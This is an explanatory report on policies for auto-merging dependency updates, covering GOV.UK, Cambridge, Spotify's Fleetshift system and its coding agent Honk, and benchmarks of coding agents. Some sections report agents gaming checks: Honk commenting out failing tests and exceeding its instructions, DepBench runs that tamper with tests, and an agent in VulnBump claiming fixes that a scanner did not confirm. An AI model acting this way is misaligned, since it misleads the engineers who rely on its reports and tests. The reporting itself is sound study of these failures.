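Maintainers who decide by **version number** usually let minor releases merge alone but not major ones. GOV.UK's proposal, *Allow auto-merging of 'internal' Dependabot PRs*, excludes major releases even when every test passes. It gives the example of Rails, a web framework whose major upgrades need manual steps that tests do not cover. *Dependabot with auto-merge*, from Norway's Nais, makes an exception for components of CI workflows and lets even their major releases merge alone. A broken component often makes CI fail, though a workflow that runs only at release time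 would not fail until then.

Renovate's maintainers say auto-merge often works well for development dependencies, the tools that only developers use, such as linters and test frameworks. If a new linter is broken, CI will probably fail, because CI runs the linter. About three-quarters of Greenkeeper's reports concerned development dependencies, so auto-merging them could remove much of the noise. This does not protect against malware, because a hijacked linter also runs on the build machine.

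An organization can limit auto-merge to updates of its own libraries, since it already controls who can change them. This gives up most of the benefit, because most dependencies come from outside the organization.

**Tests** are the most important condition for auto-merge and the hardest to check. Only 38% of the Dependabot pull requests that Rombaut and colleagues collected up to June 2021 had any CI. GOV.UK recommends that tests run more than 95% of an application's code before the application adopts continuous deployment, where merged changes go live without a manual step, but it does not enforce this. A threshold based on the share of planted faults that the tests catch would be better.

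### Three policies compared

GOV.UK runs its own merging service, *govuk-dependabot-merger*, which teams have to opt in to. By default it merges patch and minor releases of GOV.UK's internal libraries. Teams can extend it to outside libraries or set a rule for one dependency, such as accepting only patch releases of Rails.

The Office of the Public Guardian, part of Britain's Ministry of Justice, proposed a trial of auto-merge on its Sirius system in *Dependency auto-merge policy* (2023), although its general guidance advises against the practice. The team would group all patch and minor updates into one pull request, which would merge automatically wherever the team judged the tests adequate. Where test coverage was uneven, the team would split the group by directory or programming language so that the well-tested parts could still merge automatically.

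The University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot* describes three preset levels for the university's developers. "Gentle" covers patch releases and a few changes considered uncontroversial, "moderate" adds minor releases, and "disabled" turns auto-merge off. It advises developers to choose a level by how much they trust their CI, because the exact list of updates at each level may change. "Moderate" became the default on 10 August 2026.

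| | GOV.UK | Sirius (proposal) | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a project joins | opts in | team judges its tests adequate | included unless it opts out |
| Merges alone by default | internal patch and minor | patch and minor | patch, minor and lockfile refreshes |
| Major releases | by hand unless a team allows them | by hand, one at a time | by hand |
| Wait before proposing | three days suggested for most packages | three days | three days, since 13 October 2026 |
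| When merges happen | not on weekends or bank holidays | not specified | working hours, Monday to Friday |

Cambridge has the boldest default of the three, because a project with poor tests gets auto-merge unless someone turns it off. Under the guide, anyone who turns it off should record why, and the sample explanation describes a project with minimal tests that staff deploy by hand. An opt-out rule covers projects that nobody actively maintains, which gain most from automatic updates but are also likely to have the weakest tests.

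The policies conflict on whether to auto-merge lockfile refreshes, which move every package to the newest version that the manifest allows. Renovate's maintainers say these are probably the lowest-risk updates to auto-merge, and the University of Cambridge includes them even at its gentle level. Sirius excludes them because a refresh could bring in releases less than three days old. Cambridge's *How to get started with renovatebot* partly supports this concern, noting that as of October 2026 its waiting period for new releases did not yet apply to refreshes made by Poetry, a Python package manager.

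Sirius has the better argument, because a lockfile refresh can change dozens of transitive dependencies at once without touching the manifest, and tests check them less well than direct ones. Buffer's outage also began with a lockfile that changed more than anyone intended.

### GOV.UK's strict rule and why it failed

In early 2023, a quarter of the GOV.UK developers who answered a survey said they struggled with the number of Dependabot pull requests. One internal library of page components had 18 minor or patch releases between October 2022 and January 2023. Because 32 applications used the library, those releases led to 576 pull requests. Developers spent almost ten hours approving their own organization's code, assuming each pull request took about a minute.

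GOV.UK's proposal allowed auto-merge on five conditions: the library was internal, the application deployed continuously, CI passed, the release was minor or patch, and the merge happened in office hours. Continuous deployment puts a bad merge live at once, but GOV.UK reasoned that these were its best-tested applications and that staff would notice a fault while its cause was still recent. A faulty update that sat unreleased for weeks would be harder to diagnose.

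GOV.UK considered a sixth condition that would have excluded any update that also changed an outside library. It rejected the condition because developers would already have checked an outside library before building it into an internal one. It wrote that the rule would "negate the entire purpose" of the proposal.

That reasoning overlooked the fact that Bundler, the Ruby package manager, also updates transitive dependencies when the new release doesn't require it. A decision record for *govuk-dependabot-merger* (2023), dated 24 July, shows that updating the page-components library from 35.3.2 to 35.3.5 also updated four outside libraries. Nobody had necessarily checked those four versions. The team therefore adopted the strict rule after all, which is why the service made only one merge in three months.

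Bundler's `--conservative` option leaves the other libraries unchanged, but Dependabot had no setting for it. The team dropped the rule on 17 November 2023, and merges rose immediately, according to the later record for *govuk-dependabot-merger* (2023).

The July record had described this risk. The maintainer of an outside library could wait for a new release of a GOV.UK library and publish a malicious version of their own at the same time. Dependabot would put both updates in one pull request, the service would approve it, and the malicious code would reach production if the final automated tests passed. In November the team called this a "small but acceptable attack vector".

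The danger is somewhat wider than that, because any hijacked release on the registry when Bundler ran could arrive in the same way, even if the attacker wasn't watching GOV.UK. But the strict rule probably added little safety, since developers had to merge all the rejected updates by hand, and few reviewed updates thoroughly.

When GOV.UK proposed letting teams include outside libraries, its auto-merge service had already merged almost 200 pull requests without an incident, and nearly all of them changed at least one outside library. That record is encouraging about ordinary faults, although a true incident rate of 1.5% would still produce a clean run of 200 about one time in 20. It is almost no evidence about the risk of a rare, deliberate attack.

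### Should updates be the default?

*Automatic merging of dependency update PRs* (2023), from the consultancy Thoughtworks, supports auto-merge but requires unit, functional and performance tests, plus a security scan. Thoughtworks recommends that teams willing to release whatever passes these checks merge dependency updates automatically, even when they include major versions of indirect dependencies. Renovate's maintainers are less strict, asking mainly for good test coverage where an update affects production.

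Filippo Valsorda, who led the security team for the programming language Go in 2020–2021, argues against taking each update as it appears. In *Turn Dependabot Off*, he describes how in February 2026 he published a one-line security fix to a function that almost nobody used. Dependabot opened thousands of pull requests in projects the flaw did not affect. It also displayed a compatibility score of 73%, which suggested the harmless change was breaking about a quarter of the projects that tried it.

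Valsorda's larger worry is that people flooded with irrelevant alerts will come to treat a real vulnerability as one more version bump. They may also need to replace passwords or warn users, which merging the update doesn't do. Valsorda recommends a scanner that checks whether the project can actually reach the vulnerable function. For routine updates, Valsorda recommends that CI test the project every day against the latest version of every dependency, without merging any of them. Developers then learn about breakage early and can update on their own schedule. New malware would reach only the CI machine, which Valsorda suggests isolating.

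This plan also makes tracing easier, because a daily test shows roughly when a release started to cause trouble, even if the team later adopts 20 updates at once. It suits Go particularly well, since Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions. But it depends on somebody eventually doing the updating. A neglected project can't count on that, so auto-merge with decent tests is probably safer there.

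### What does a hurried approval add?

Another team in the Ministry of Justice still has people approve each update. The ministry's *How to review Dependabot pull requests* describes an automatic message in the team's chat channel that lists the open pull requests at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00. A person who approves an update can know things that CI does not check, for example that a big launch is due tomorrow or that the release notes call for a manual step.

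Evidence suggests that people seldom use the opportunity to review updates before they merge. In GOV.UK's survey, more than 90% of respondents did not fully follow the guidance on reviewing Dependabot's pull requests, and 58.3% did not know it existed. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) found that people and bots together merged 98.46% of Renovate's pull requests in the scientific software community nf-core, a higher share than for pull requests written by humans. The updates may have been good, and the study does not separate manual merges from automatic ones. But if reviewers approve almost every update, they cannot be stopping many bad ones.

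Nobody seems to have measured how many broken updates a quick look catches, so any estimate of its value has to assume a figure. Suppose a project gets 200 green updates a year, five or six of them broken, and a one-minute look at each update catches a tenth of the broken ones. Reviewers would spend a little over three hours a year to stop about half a broken update, or roughly six hours for each one stopped. If they instead read each update carefully for an hour and caught half of the broken ones, they would spend more than 70 hours for each one stopped. Both kinds of review might be worth the time for software that controls medical equipment, but neither is for a website whose maintainers can undo a bad merge in minutes.

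Careful review can also miss deliberate attacks, because reviewers usually read the code on GitHub and the package in the registry may contain something else. In its guide, GOV.UK now tells teams to auto-merge whenever possible and admits that human review "may not offer significant security benefits". It reserves closer inspection for cases where a reviewer has something specific to look for, such as an unfamiliar library with a single maintainer. It advises reviewers in those cases to search the code for oddities like encoded text and confirm that a regular contributor made the release.

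The University of Cambridge automates approval as well as merging. Its rules require someone other than the author to approve each change, so a second bot approves the updates that Renovate has marked for auto-merge. The university's *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests* argues that this is "no scarier" than a developer clicking GitLab's auto-merge button, which its teams do all the time. The second bot runs only during the working day, so that someone is likely to be there to undo a bad merge. This keeps the most useful part of human involvement without requiring anyone to approve 200 version updates a year.

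## How did Spotify merge most of its automated changes without review?

Spotify merged more than three-quarters of its automated pull requests in 2022 without anyone approving them. It tried out changes across many repositories before merging them, required each repository's tests to pass, and traced later failures back to the changes that might have caused them. Its engineers have published the fullest public account of auto-merge at a large company. The account also covers Spotify's adoption of a coding agent in 2025 and a failure that affected users in 2026.

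### Why Spotify stopped waiting for reviewers

Spotify keeps most of its code in thousands of repositories, each with one program or a few related ones. The number of programs grew much faster than the number of engineers. According to Spotify, one upgrade of its Java runtime, the software that runs Java programs, took eight months and about 2,000 partly automated pull requests. A new version of the company's framework for backend services took around 200 days to reach 70% of those services.

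Spotify had already used Dependabot and its own scripts, but staff had to keep asking teams to merge the last of the pull requests. In 2021 it began making the developers of each internal library responsible for updating everyone who used it. These developers now changed other teams' code themselves instead of emailing them a deadline.

For its Java services, Spotify also sped up its move to a shared list of library versions, called a bill of materials or BOM. Each service's manifest names one version of the BOM, so a one-line edit updates many libraries together. Spotify tests the libraries in each proposed BOM against one another. This could catch a conflict like the one between `mongodb` and `login-store` on the example website before any service received the update. By 2023, 96% of production backend services used the BOM, and 80% were on a version less than seven days old. However, a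 bad BOM can also reach nearly every service within days.

### Four programs between an edit and production

A program called Fleetshift makes the changes. An engineer writes a script that edits code, then packages the script with the tools it needs and lists the repositories to change. Fleetshift runs the script on a copy of each repository and opens a pull request with the result. The script might raise one version number or replace every call to an old function. Some scripts run every weekday, including the one that moves services to the latest BOM.

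Before opening any pull requests, the engineer can test the script with Fleetsweep, which applies the change to a temporary branch in each repository, runs CI and collects the results. If 30 repositories out of 1,000 fail, the engineer can fix the script before other teams see the change. Engineers often run Fleetsweep when they suspect a library upgrade will break something.

The automerger then merges the pull requests that pass their tests. GitHub offers auto-merge, but Spotify built its own tool to get more control over how and when merges happen. The automerger limits how many changes merge at once, to avoid overloading the company's build and deployment systems. As Spotify described it in 2023, the tool merged changes only during the owning team's working hours, and never on weekends or holidays.

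A service called Firewatch records every automatically merged change and receives reports of failed deployments. If too many failures follow the same change, Firewatch alerts the change's author. Suppose 1% of deployments normally fail and 500 services merge the same update. Five failures would be expected, but 25 would suggest a problem with the update. Each of those 25 teams would see only its own failed deployment and might waste hours looking for a fault in its own code.

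Firewatch also makes the author of a change responsible for what happens after the merge. The Office of the Public Guardian thought auto-merge left no one with that responsibility. The author probably understands the change better than a hurried reviewer would.

### Who decides whether a repository takes part?

At Spotify, a change's author decides whether it merges automatically, rather than each repository's maintainers. Teams can opt a repository out, but they must record a reason, and Spotify encourages them to set an end date. In 2023 only about 50 repositories out of thousands had opted out.

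Like the University of Cambridge's default, Spotify's covers repositories with poor tests. Spotify argues that a bad change that passes the tests should prompt the owners to write better ones. That may be fair in the long run, but the change could harm users before the tests improve.

Besides waiting for owners to respond, Spotify improved tests for some programs and added canary testing, which tries a new version on a small part of the live system before deploying it everywhere. It also began to rebuild and redeploy every program at least once a week, which makes people less likely to blame the latest update for an older problem. If a program has gone months without a deployment, the next one may fail because of something that changed long ago.

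The company introduced auto-merge slowly too. At first the automerger handled only BOM updates for one group of services, and Spotify added others in phases based on how critical they were. The most important repositories still had to pass extra checks before any automatic merge. By 2023 Spotify was using the automerger for several dozen kinds of change a day.

### Updating a few repositories first

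Tests before merging were least reliable for data pipelines, which process large sets of records in batches. A pipeline's tests usually check its calculations, but they are much worse at showing how dozens of libraries will behave together in Google's cloud. Most pipelines run only once an hour or once a day, so a fault may appear long after the merge. A faulty pipeline can also write wrong data without raising an error.

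Spotify therefore added staged rollout to Fleetshift. The author divides the repositories into groups called cohorts, which Fleetshift updates in order. Before updating a later cohort, Fleetshift uses Firewatch's records to check that enough repositories in earlier cohorts have run the new version with a success rate above a set threshold.

Suppose 100 pipelines use a library and its authors release version 2.4. They put the 10 least important pipelines in the first cohort, another 30 in the second and the 60 most important in the third. They count a pipeline as healthy if more than 95% of its runs on 2.4 succeed. The rollout continues only while at least 80% of the updated pipelines are healthy.

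| End of day | Pipelines on 2.4 | Healthy | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 9 (90%) | update the second cohort |
| Tuesday | 40 | 28 (70%) | keep the third cohort on the old version |

The update has broken 12 pipelines, none of them among the most important. If Fleetshift had updated all 100 on Monday and the last 60 had failed at the same rate as the first 40, it would have broken 30, including 18 important ones. Someone still has to repair the 12, because holding back the third cohort doesn't fix pipelines that already have the bad version.

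Spotify assigns pipelines to cohorts based on the importance of their data and the quality of their tests and monitoring. It also stages the daily BOM update, so the most critical backend system gets a new version only after most other backend programs have deployed it successfully.

Staging works better against crashes than against silent corruption, even though corruption was one of the reasons for introducing it. Firewatch counts failed runs, so a pipeline that writes wrong data without an error could still help a bad version advance. Staging then helps mainly by putting the least important data at risk first and giving people more time to notice. Malware that causes no failures could advance the same way.

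A staged rollout resembles a cooldown, except that the wait ends after enough successful runs instead of a fixed number of days. It also reduces the free-rider problem for ordinary faults, because Spotify's own less important programs run each version before the rest do.

Waiting for those runs takes time. New releases of Scio, the library that many of the pipelines use, now take about 30 days to spread widely, down from about 300. Releases of the backend framework take less than seven days. Staging and infrequent pipeline runs probably explain part of why Scio takes longer.

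### What Spotify gained

In 2022 Spotify's Fleetshift opened more than 270,000 pull requests. The automerger merged 77% of them, and people merged another 11%. Only about 35% of Dependabot's pull requests across GitHub were merged in 2025, though many of the pull requests Dependabot opened were for neglected projects. Spotify's merged changes averaged about 17 lines.

The clearest gain was speed, for security fixes as well as new versions of the backend framework. In late 2021, after researchers discovered a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a Java library for recording what a program does, Spotify updated 80% of its production backend services within nine hours.

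Engineers seem to have liked the system. More than 80% of those surveyed said it had improved the quality of their code, and teams often asked why certain changes still needed their approval. Some needed it by design, because Fleetshift also sends recommendations, such as switching to a cheaper type of cloud storage, that the owning team can accept or ignore.

Spotify's accounts of the system do not include the number of merges that broke something, which other companies would need to know before copying it. Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have meant about 200 bad merges in 2022.

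The number of automated pull requests at Spotify has kept growing, and was 652,000 in 2024, according to Splunk's *Beyond the Music*. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that by June 2026 the company had merged more than 2.5 million in total, most of them without human involvement. Netflix has a similar system. *From Lag to Lightning*, by Netflix engineers Perez Alcolea and Chipman (2025), describes dependency updates that reach production in hours across thousands of repositories with no manual work and are monitored after deployment.

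### Honk, an agent in place of a script

Scripts work best when every repository needs nearly the same edit. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* reports that the script for updating Java dependencies had grown to more than 20,000 lines, mostly to handle unusual cases. Few teams had the time or skill to write scripts for more complicated changes. Automated migrations could reach 70% of the company's programs in under a week, but the other 30% were extremely difficult, according to InfoQ's *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (2026), which covers a talk by two Spotify engineers.

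In 2025 Spotify began giving these harder changes to a coding agent it named Honk. An engineer describes the change in writing, and the agent edits each repository to match. Fleetshift still selects the repositories and tracks the pull requests. One early job moved data pipelines to a version of Scio with breaking changes, which required editing the pipelines' code as well as their version numbers.

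The first agent Spotify built handled one-line edits but tended to forget the task during longer ones. Spotify then switched to Anthropic's Claude Code, which it had used for about 50 migrations by November 2025.

#### Limits and checks

Unlike Dependabot, Honk can edit any file in a repository, so Spotify restricted what else the agent could do. In the setup described in Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), it could run only approved commands and could not push code to GitHub; other software did that. It also had no tools for searching the company's other code or documentation, so the engineer's instructions had to contain everything it needed.

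According to a later part of *Background Coding Agents* (2025), Spotify checked the work with programs called verifiers, which format, build and test the code. The agent receives a short list of errors to fix. If any verifier still fails at the end, no pull request opens. At first the verifiers ran only on Linux, so they could not build iPhone apps. By March 2026 Honk was using the company's ordinary CI systems instead and opening a pull request only after the full build passed.

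Spotify also used a second language model, the judge, to compare each finished change with the engineer's instructions. It rejected about a quarter of several thousand sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected itself in half of those cases, so about one session in eight ended with a rejected change. Spotify had not measured the judge's accuracy, so some of those changes may have been fine. Spotify's engineers later concluded that the judge was too rigid and blocked valid changes. They removed it once newer models could follow instructions to verify their own work.

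#### How the agent fails

Spotify sorts the agent's failures into three types:

- **No pull request.** An engineer may have to make the change by hand, but this is only a minor annoyance.
- **A pull request that fails CI.** An engineer must decide whether to repair half-finished work.
- **A pull request that passes CI but does the wrong thing.** Spotify considers this the most serious type, because such errors are hard to spot in a change that covers thousands of programs.

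Weak tests are one cause of the last type. Early on, the agent also took shortcuts to get a passing build that Dependabot can't take, such as commenting out a failing test or moving a program to an older version of Java.

In April 2026, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* described an effort to replace two heavily used datasets that fed about 1,800 data pipelines. The agent, Honk, often guessed wrongly about which old field corresponded to which new one until the team gave it explicit mapping tables. The team gave up on using Honk for the pipelines built with Scio because they varied too much. The remaining pipelines rarely had tests that could run during a build, so their owners tested the changes by hand before merging them.

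The team completed 240 pull requests this way and estimated that Honk had saved ten weeks of engineering work. That figure looks high, since the whole migration was also estimated to take ten weeks by hand, including the Scio pipelines that Honk never handled.

#### More changes than people can review

Spotify had merged more than 1,500 pull requests from its agent, Honk, by late 2025. In March 2026 its engineers said Honk was producing 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days, up from 1,000 every three months half a year earlier. That rate of 100 a day was about a twentieth of the 2024 daily average for all automated pull requests, so scripts were probably still making most of the automated changes.

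Honk used Fleetshift's rollout system, but people still reviewed most of its work. ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of the same talk, describes human review as the final check and says the team was still working out which of the agent's changes could merge automatically, with documentation as one candidate. Spotify's high auto-merge rate therefore reflects mostly routine, scripted changes and is weak evidence on whether agents' changes can safely merge without review.

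Review had become the bottleneck by then. Spotify responded in part by letting the engineer in charge of a migration approve that migration's pull requests, even in repositories that other teams owned. It also built an inbox to help people decide what to review first. Its larger plan is to make its programs more alike, so that the agent makes fewer mistakes and reviewers see fewer unusual cases.

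The pressure has kept growing. In June 2026 Spotify reported that its engineers were opening pull requests 76% more often, mostly with an agent's help. It had just completed a Java migration across its backend services in three days, while the earlier runtime upgrade had taken eight months. By October, monthly merged changes had more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

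### The upgrade that passed its checks

In September 2026 Spotify's head of technology and platforms, Tyson Singer, disclosed in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that an automated dependency upgrade had passed the company's checks but failed in production earlier that year, affecting users. Singer does not name the library or say how long the problem lasted, how many people it affected or whether the rollout was staged. The upgrade presumably merged automatically, as the vast majority of Spotify's fleet-wide changes do.

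Spotify's response is to strengthen safeguards, add capacity for rollbacks, and schedule automated changes during the owning team's working hours. Singer gives no further details, so it is hard to judge whether these measures would have prevented the failure or only shortened it.

To undo an update in 1,000 repositories, a company may have to rebuild and redeploy 1,000 programs, a problem that a small project does not have. If the company's systems can handle 200 an hour, the last program will run the faulty version for another five hours. More rollback capacity would shorten that delay. Slower merging would too, because fewer programs would have the faulty version by the time someone noticed it.

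The working-hours rule is the most puzzling remedy, because Spotify had said in 2023 that the automerger already followed it. Perhaps the company had relaxed the rule as the number of changes grew, or some automated changes did not go through the automerger. The rule may also have covered merges but not later deployments. A pipeline that merges an update at 4 p.m. and runs at midnight can still fail when nobody is at work, so a working-hours rule should account for when the new code will first run.

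## Can language-model agents make the updates that bots cannot?

Coding agents can finish many of the updates that a bot leaves unfinished, but they still fail often. In a benchmark of updates that required changes to a project's own code, the best agent completed about half. In October 2026, a newer model passed between 60% and 90% of a set of security upgrades, depending on the software and data it had to work with, though many of these upgrades were easier. Spotify's Honk does the same kind of work, but benchmarks show more clearly where such agents go wrong.

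### What the bot leaves undone

The `glob` update mentioned earlier, from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3, shows the gap. The library finds files whose names match a pattern. In version 8, a program gave `glob` a function to run when the search finished. Version 10 instead returns a promise, an object that delivers the list of files once it is ready. Programs also have to import the library differently. If the example website used `glob` to fill a photo gallery, its developers would have to make this edit:

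```js
// glob 8
const glob = require("glob");
glob("images/*.jpg", (err, files) => showGallery(files));

// glob 10
const { glob } = require("glob");
glob("images/*.jpg").then((files) => showGallery(files));
```

Dependabot doesn't make this edit, so the gallery stops working. Somebody has to find and rewrite every place that calls `glob`, directly or through another function.

### How DepBench tests agents

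*Update from Hell* introduces DepBench, a benchmark built from pull requests like this one. The researchers collected 4,660 candidate update pull requests from more than 400 GitHub repositories and turned 203 of them into tasks. Sixty-eight of the tasks come from npm or Yarn, 65 from Maven, 40 from Go, 20 from Rust's package manager Cargo and 10 from Python.

The researchers split each original pull request into the version change, the repair to the project's code and the test changes. They hid the repair and the test changes from the agent, then used the hidden tests to judge its work. They also removed later history from the repository and restricted access to the original solution, but the agent could still download packages and read documentation.

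Before accepting a task, the researchers tested the project in four states, with different parts of the original pull request applied. They kept the task only if passing the held-out tests required both the new version and the code repair. An agent therefore can't pass by only raising the version number or only rewriting the code.

The study tested ten combinations of a model and a harness, which is the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The table shows how many of the 203 tasks each combination passed.

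| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | 100 | 88 | 57 |
| Codex | 99 | not tested | not tested |
| OpenCode | 81 | 79 | 53 |
| Claude Code | 70 | 84 | 57 |

The best result was 100 tasks, or 49.3%, in the version of the paper dated 24 November 2026. The abstract gives 104, apparently left over from an earlier version. Newer models have since replaced all three models, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

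GPT-5.5 passed 30 more tasks in the Copilot CLI harness than in Claude Code. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in any harness. A team can't assume that a model's score in one harness will hold in another.

Of the 203 tasks, 138 (68%) were passed by at least one combination, and the other 65 by none. Running several agents on the same update might therefore help, but only if the team can identify a correct result without the held-out tests.

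### How the agents failed

The ten combinations failed 1,262 times in total. One failed run could receive several labels.

| Label | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 460 | 36.5% |
| Wrong behaviour after the update | 397 | 31.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the problem | 361 | 28.6% |
| Installation or build failure | 215 | 17.0% |
| Ran out of time | 187 | 14.8% |
| Made no upgrade | 154 | 12.2% |
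| Fault in the test environment or a service | 74 | 5.9% |
| Test tampering | 71 | 5.6% |

Two language models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each read every failed run and assigned these labels, and a third, GPT-6 Astra, settled their disagreements. Before those were settled, the first two agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranking of the top three labels is therefore less certain than the decimals make it look. The test-tampering label applied only when an agent weakened or bypassed tests in a way that decided the outcome, so harmless edits to tests did not count.

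#### A type changed in only some places

One task was to update a Go library for connecting to GitLab, a code-hosting site, from version 0.161.1 to 1.2.0. The new version changed the type of the numbers that identify merge requests (GitLab's pull requests) from `int` to `int64`, which can hold large numbers on any machine.

Codex and Copilot CLI, both with GPT-5.5, changed the code that calls the library. But a helper function further along converted the identifiers back to `int` and returned them as a list, so the held-out test failed because it required a list of `int64`.

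The benchmark counts this as an incomplete migration, but the agents' choice was fairly defensible. The library's migration guide allows developers to convert the values back to `int`, and Go's `int` is just as large on most modern servers. The held-out tests check for the original developer's solution, which the agents could not see. Some of DepBench's failures may therefore be workable repairs, though the paper does not estimate how many.

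#### Old behaviour that should have gone

The database ArcadeDB uses the Gremlin query language through the TinkerPop library. One task was to upgrade TinkerPop from 3.7.4 to 3.8.0. In the new version, adding one to the largest whole number that fits in the `long` type causes an overflow error, but ArcadeDB's old test expected a number. TinkerPop's upgrade guide lists this as a breaking change.

Both agents noticed the difference and wrote code to restore the old result. Both failed because the held-out test checked for the error. This is a clearer mistake than the one with GitLab's identifiers, because the agents undid part of the update they were supposed to adopt. The old test probably contributed to the mistake, since restoring the old result would have made it pass.

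### Why these updates are unusually hard

In a routine update, the project's existing tests remain correct, and an agent can work until they pass. In 142 of DepBench's 203 tasks, the held-out tests changed existing expectations, test data or stand-ins for the library. In those tasks, the existing tests therefore check for the old behaviour, at least in part, and the agent has to work out which are out of date.

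Tasks with larger changes to their held-out tests tended to be harder. When those tests combined several kinds of change in behaviour, all four GPT-5.5 combinations failed the same 29 of 55 tasks. When only test data or setup changed, all four failed the same 8 of 47. The held-out tests had an average of about 76 changed lines in tasks that none of the four solved, and about 37 in tasks that all four solved.

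DepBench also leaves out the easy majority of updates, because it includes only pull requests in which the code needed a repair. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* searched for update pull requests that mentioned words such as "fix" and "rollback", which should have favoured difficult cases, and still found that only 72 of 497 needed a substantive repair. If one update in ten needs code changes and an agent completes half of those, people have to finish only one update in 20, although identifying which one is the harder problem.

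### What helps an agent succeed

The DepBench researchers turned the lessons from these failures into a short written procedure called DepUpgrader. It tells the agent to:

1. Confirm that the manifest and lockfile contain the target version.
2. Read documentation for that exact version, and write down each old call, its replacement and the evidence for it.
3. Search the project for every affected import, call and wrapper.
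4. Edit them consistently, and leave compatible code alone.
5. Build and test after the last edit, then search again for old usages.

Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 passed 115 of the 203 tasks (56.7%) using this procedure, up from 49.3%. Codex improved from 99 tasks to 105, which could easily be chance. The researchers wrote the procedure after studying failures on these same tasks, so it might help less on new ones. Still, it is only a page of instructions and is easy to try.

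The second step may matter more than reading documentation. With GPT-5.5, Codex consulted documentation in 97 runs and Copilot CLI in 18, yet they passed almost the same number of tasks. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly on 95 major upgrades of ten popular libraries. Its benchmark is also called DepBench but is a different set of tasks. Adding the library's raw release notes lowered pass rates by up to 10.5 percentage points for models answering in a single reply and up to 23.2 points for agents.

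Their own method first reduces the notes to a few migration rules, such as replacing `@Before` with `@BeforeEach` in the Java testing library JUnit. It then finds the affected code and prompts the model for one complete set of edits. In July 2026 this method reached 89.5% with GPT-5.5, which scored 49.3% on the harder benchmark. The results differ partly because these migrations were famous and well documented, and because the model received about ten relevant source files instead of searching a whole repository.

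*Byam* (2025) gives a model similarly selective information: the compiler's error message, the faulty line and the differences between the two versions of the library. This suits Java updates that stop a project from compiling, but a compiler error would not reveal a change in behavior such as Gremlin's new handling of overflow.

Web search brings a smaller improvement. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave agents 178 migration tasks from 120 repositories. In spring 2026, Codex with GPT-5.4 solved 44.4% of them with its normal instructions and 48.6% when told to search as it worked. Elsewhere in the benchmark, an agent searched for advice on a newer version of the web framework Django than the project supported, then wrote code that was incompatible with the project.

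#### Agents that maintain the library

*SWE-Chain* (2026) tests agents on writing a library's new releases, rather than on updating the projects that depend on it. It covers 155 releases of nine Python packages, arranged in 12 chains. The agent starts each release from the code it wrote for the previous one, so its mistakes accumulate.

In May 2026 the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour. The average across nine combinations of agent and model was 44.8%. The best agent broke about one previously passing test for every four new tests it passed. It cost about $150 per chain of releases, or roughly $12 per release.

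The form of the instructions again made a large difference. On one chain of releases of the testing tool pytest, an agent given raw release notes and linked discussions broke about ten working tests for each new test it passed. When the same agent was given rewritten requirements that also set out expectations and limits, it broke about one working test for every seven new tests it passed. An update bot that pastes long release notes into a pull request may therefore be giving an agent the wrong kind of help.

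### A newer model on security updates

*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in October 2026 on 307 upgrades from 43 repositories. Each upgrade should remove at least one known vulnerability. To pass, an upgrade had to install cleanly, remove the vulnerability according to Snyk's scanner, build, and pass every test that had passed before. Most of the researchers work at Snyk, which sells the scanner and one of the agents tested.

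The researchers compared three agents with a plain version bump, much like the one an update bot would make, on the same 307 upgrades.

| Method | All 307 upgrades | The 163 where the plain bump failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version bump | 46.9% | 0% |
| Claude Code, no Snyk data | 59.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Code, with Snyk's scan and target version | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Snyk's own agent | 90.2% | 82.2% |

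Claude Code without Snyk's data mostly failed by leaving the vulnerability in place. In 70 of its 124 failures, it reported fixing vulnerabilities that the scanner still found. A cautious agent can easily keep the build passing this way, because a library it hasn't upgraded rarely breaks anything. Snyk's agent usually completed the upgrade, and 21 of its 30 failures broke the build or the tests, which CI would catch.

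The same weakness may exist outside benchmarks. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in real pull requests. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people.

An agent can also fail at an easy update. Without Snyk's data, Claude Code failed 20 of the 144 upgrades that the plain bump had passed. Trying the bump first and calling the agent only when it failed would have raised the number of successful upgrades from 183 to 203, with 144 fewer agent runs. Some of that gain comes from Snyk's choice of version, which the bump used and the agent did not have. The result is still a good reason to keep the bot and add an agent for the updates it fails.

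Snyk's 90.2% should be treated with some caution, and not only because the company has an interest in the result. Snyk used its own scanner both to set the tasks and to judge the results. The benchmark has no held-out tests, and 91 of the upgrades are in repositories with at most four passing tests. Each agent ran only once. Snyk's agent also introduced known vulnerabilities in 62 attempts, about twice as many as either version of Claude Code, and the score does not penalize this.

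Major upgrades remained harder for every agent, with pass rates from 42% to 81%. All three agents failed the same 23 upgrades, mostly migrations of large Java frameworks such as Spring.

| Benchmark | Date of the score | Best result | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration tasks in BeyondSWE (Chen and colleagues) | spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 48.6% |
| Releases of a library (*SWE-Chain*) | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 60.8% of new tests |
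| Famous major upgrades (Yang and colleagues) | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 with distilled rules | 89.5% |
| Security upgrades (Pasiunaite and colleagues) | October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Snyk's agent | 90.2% |
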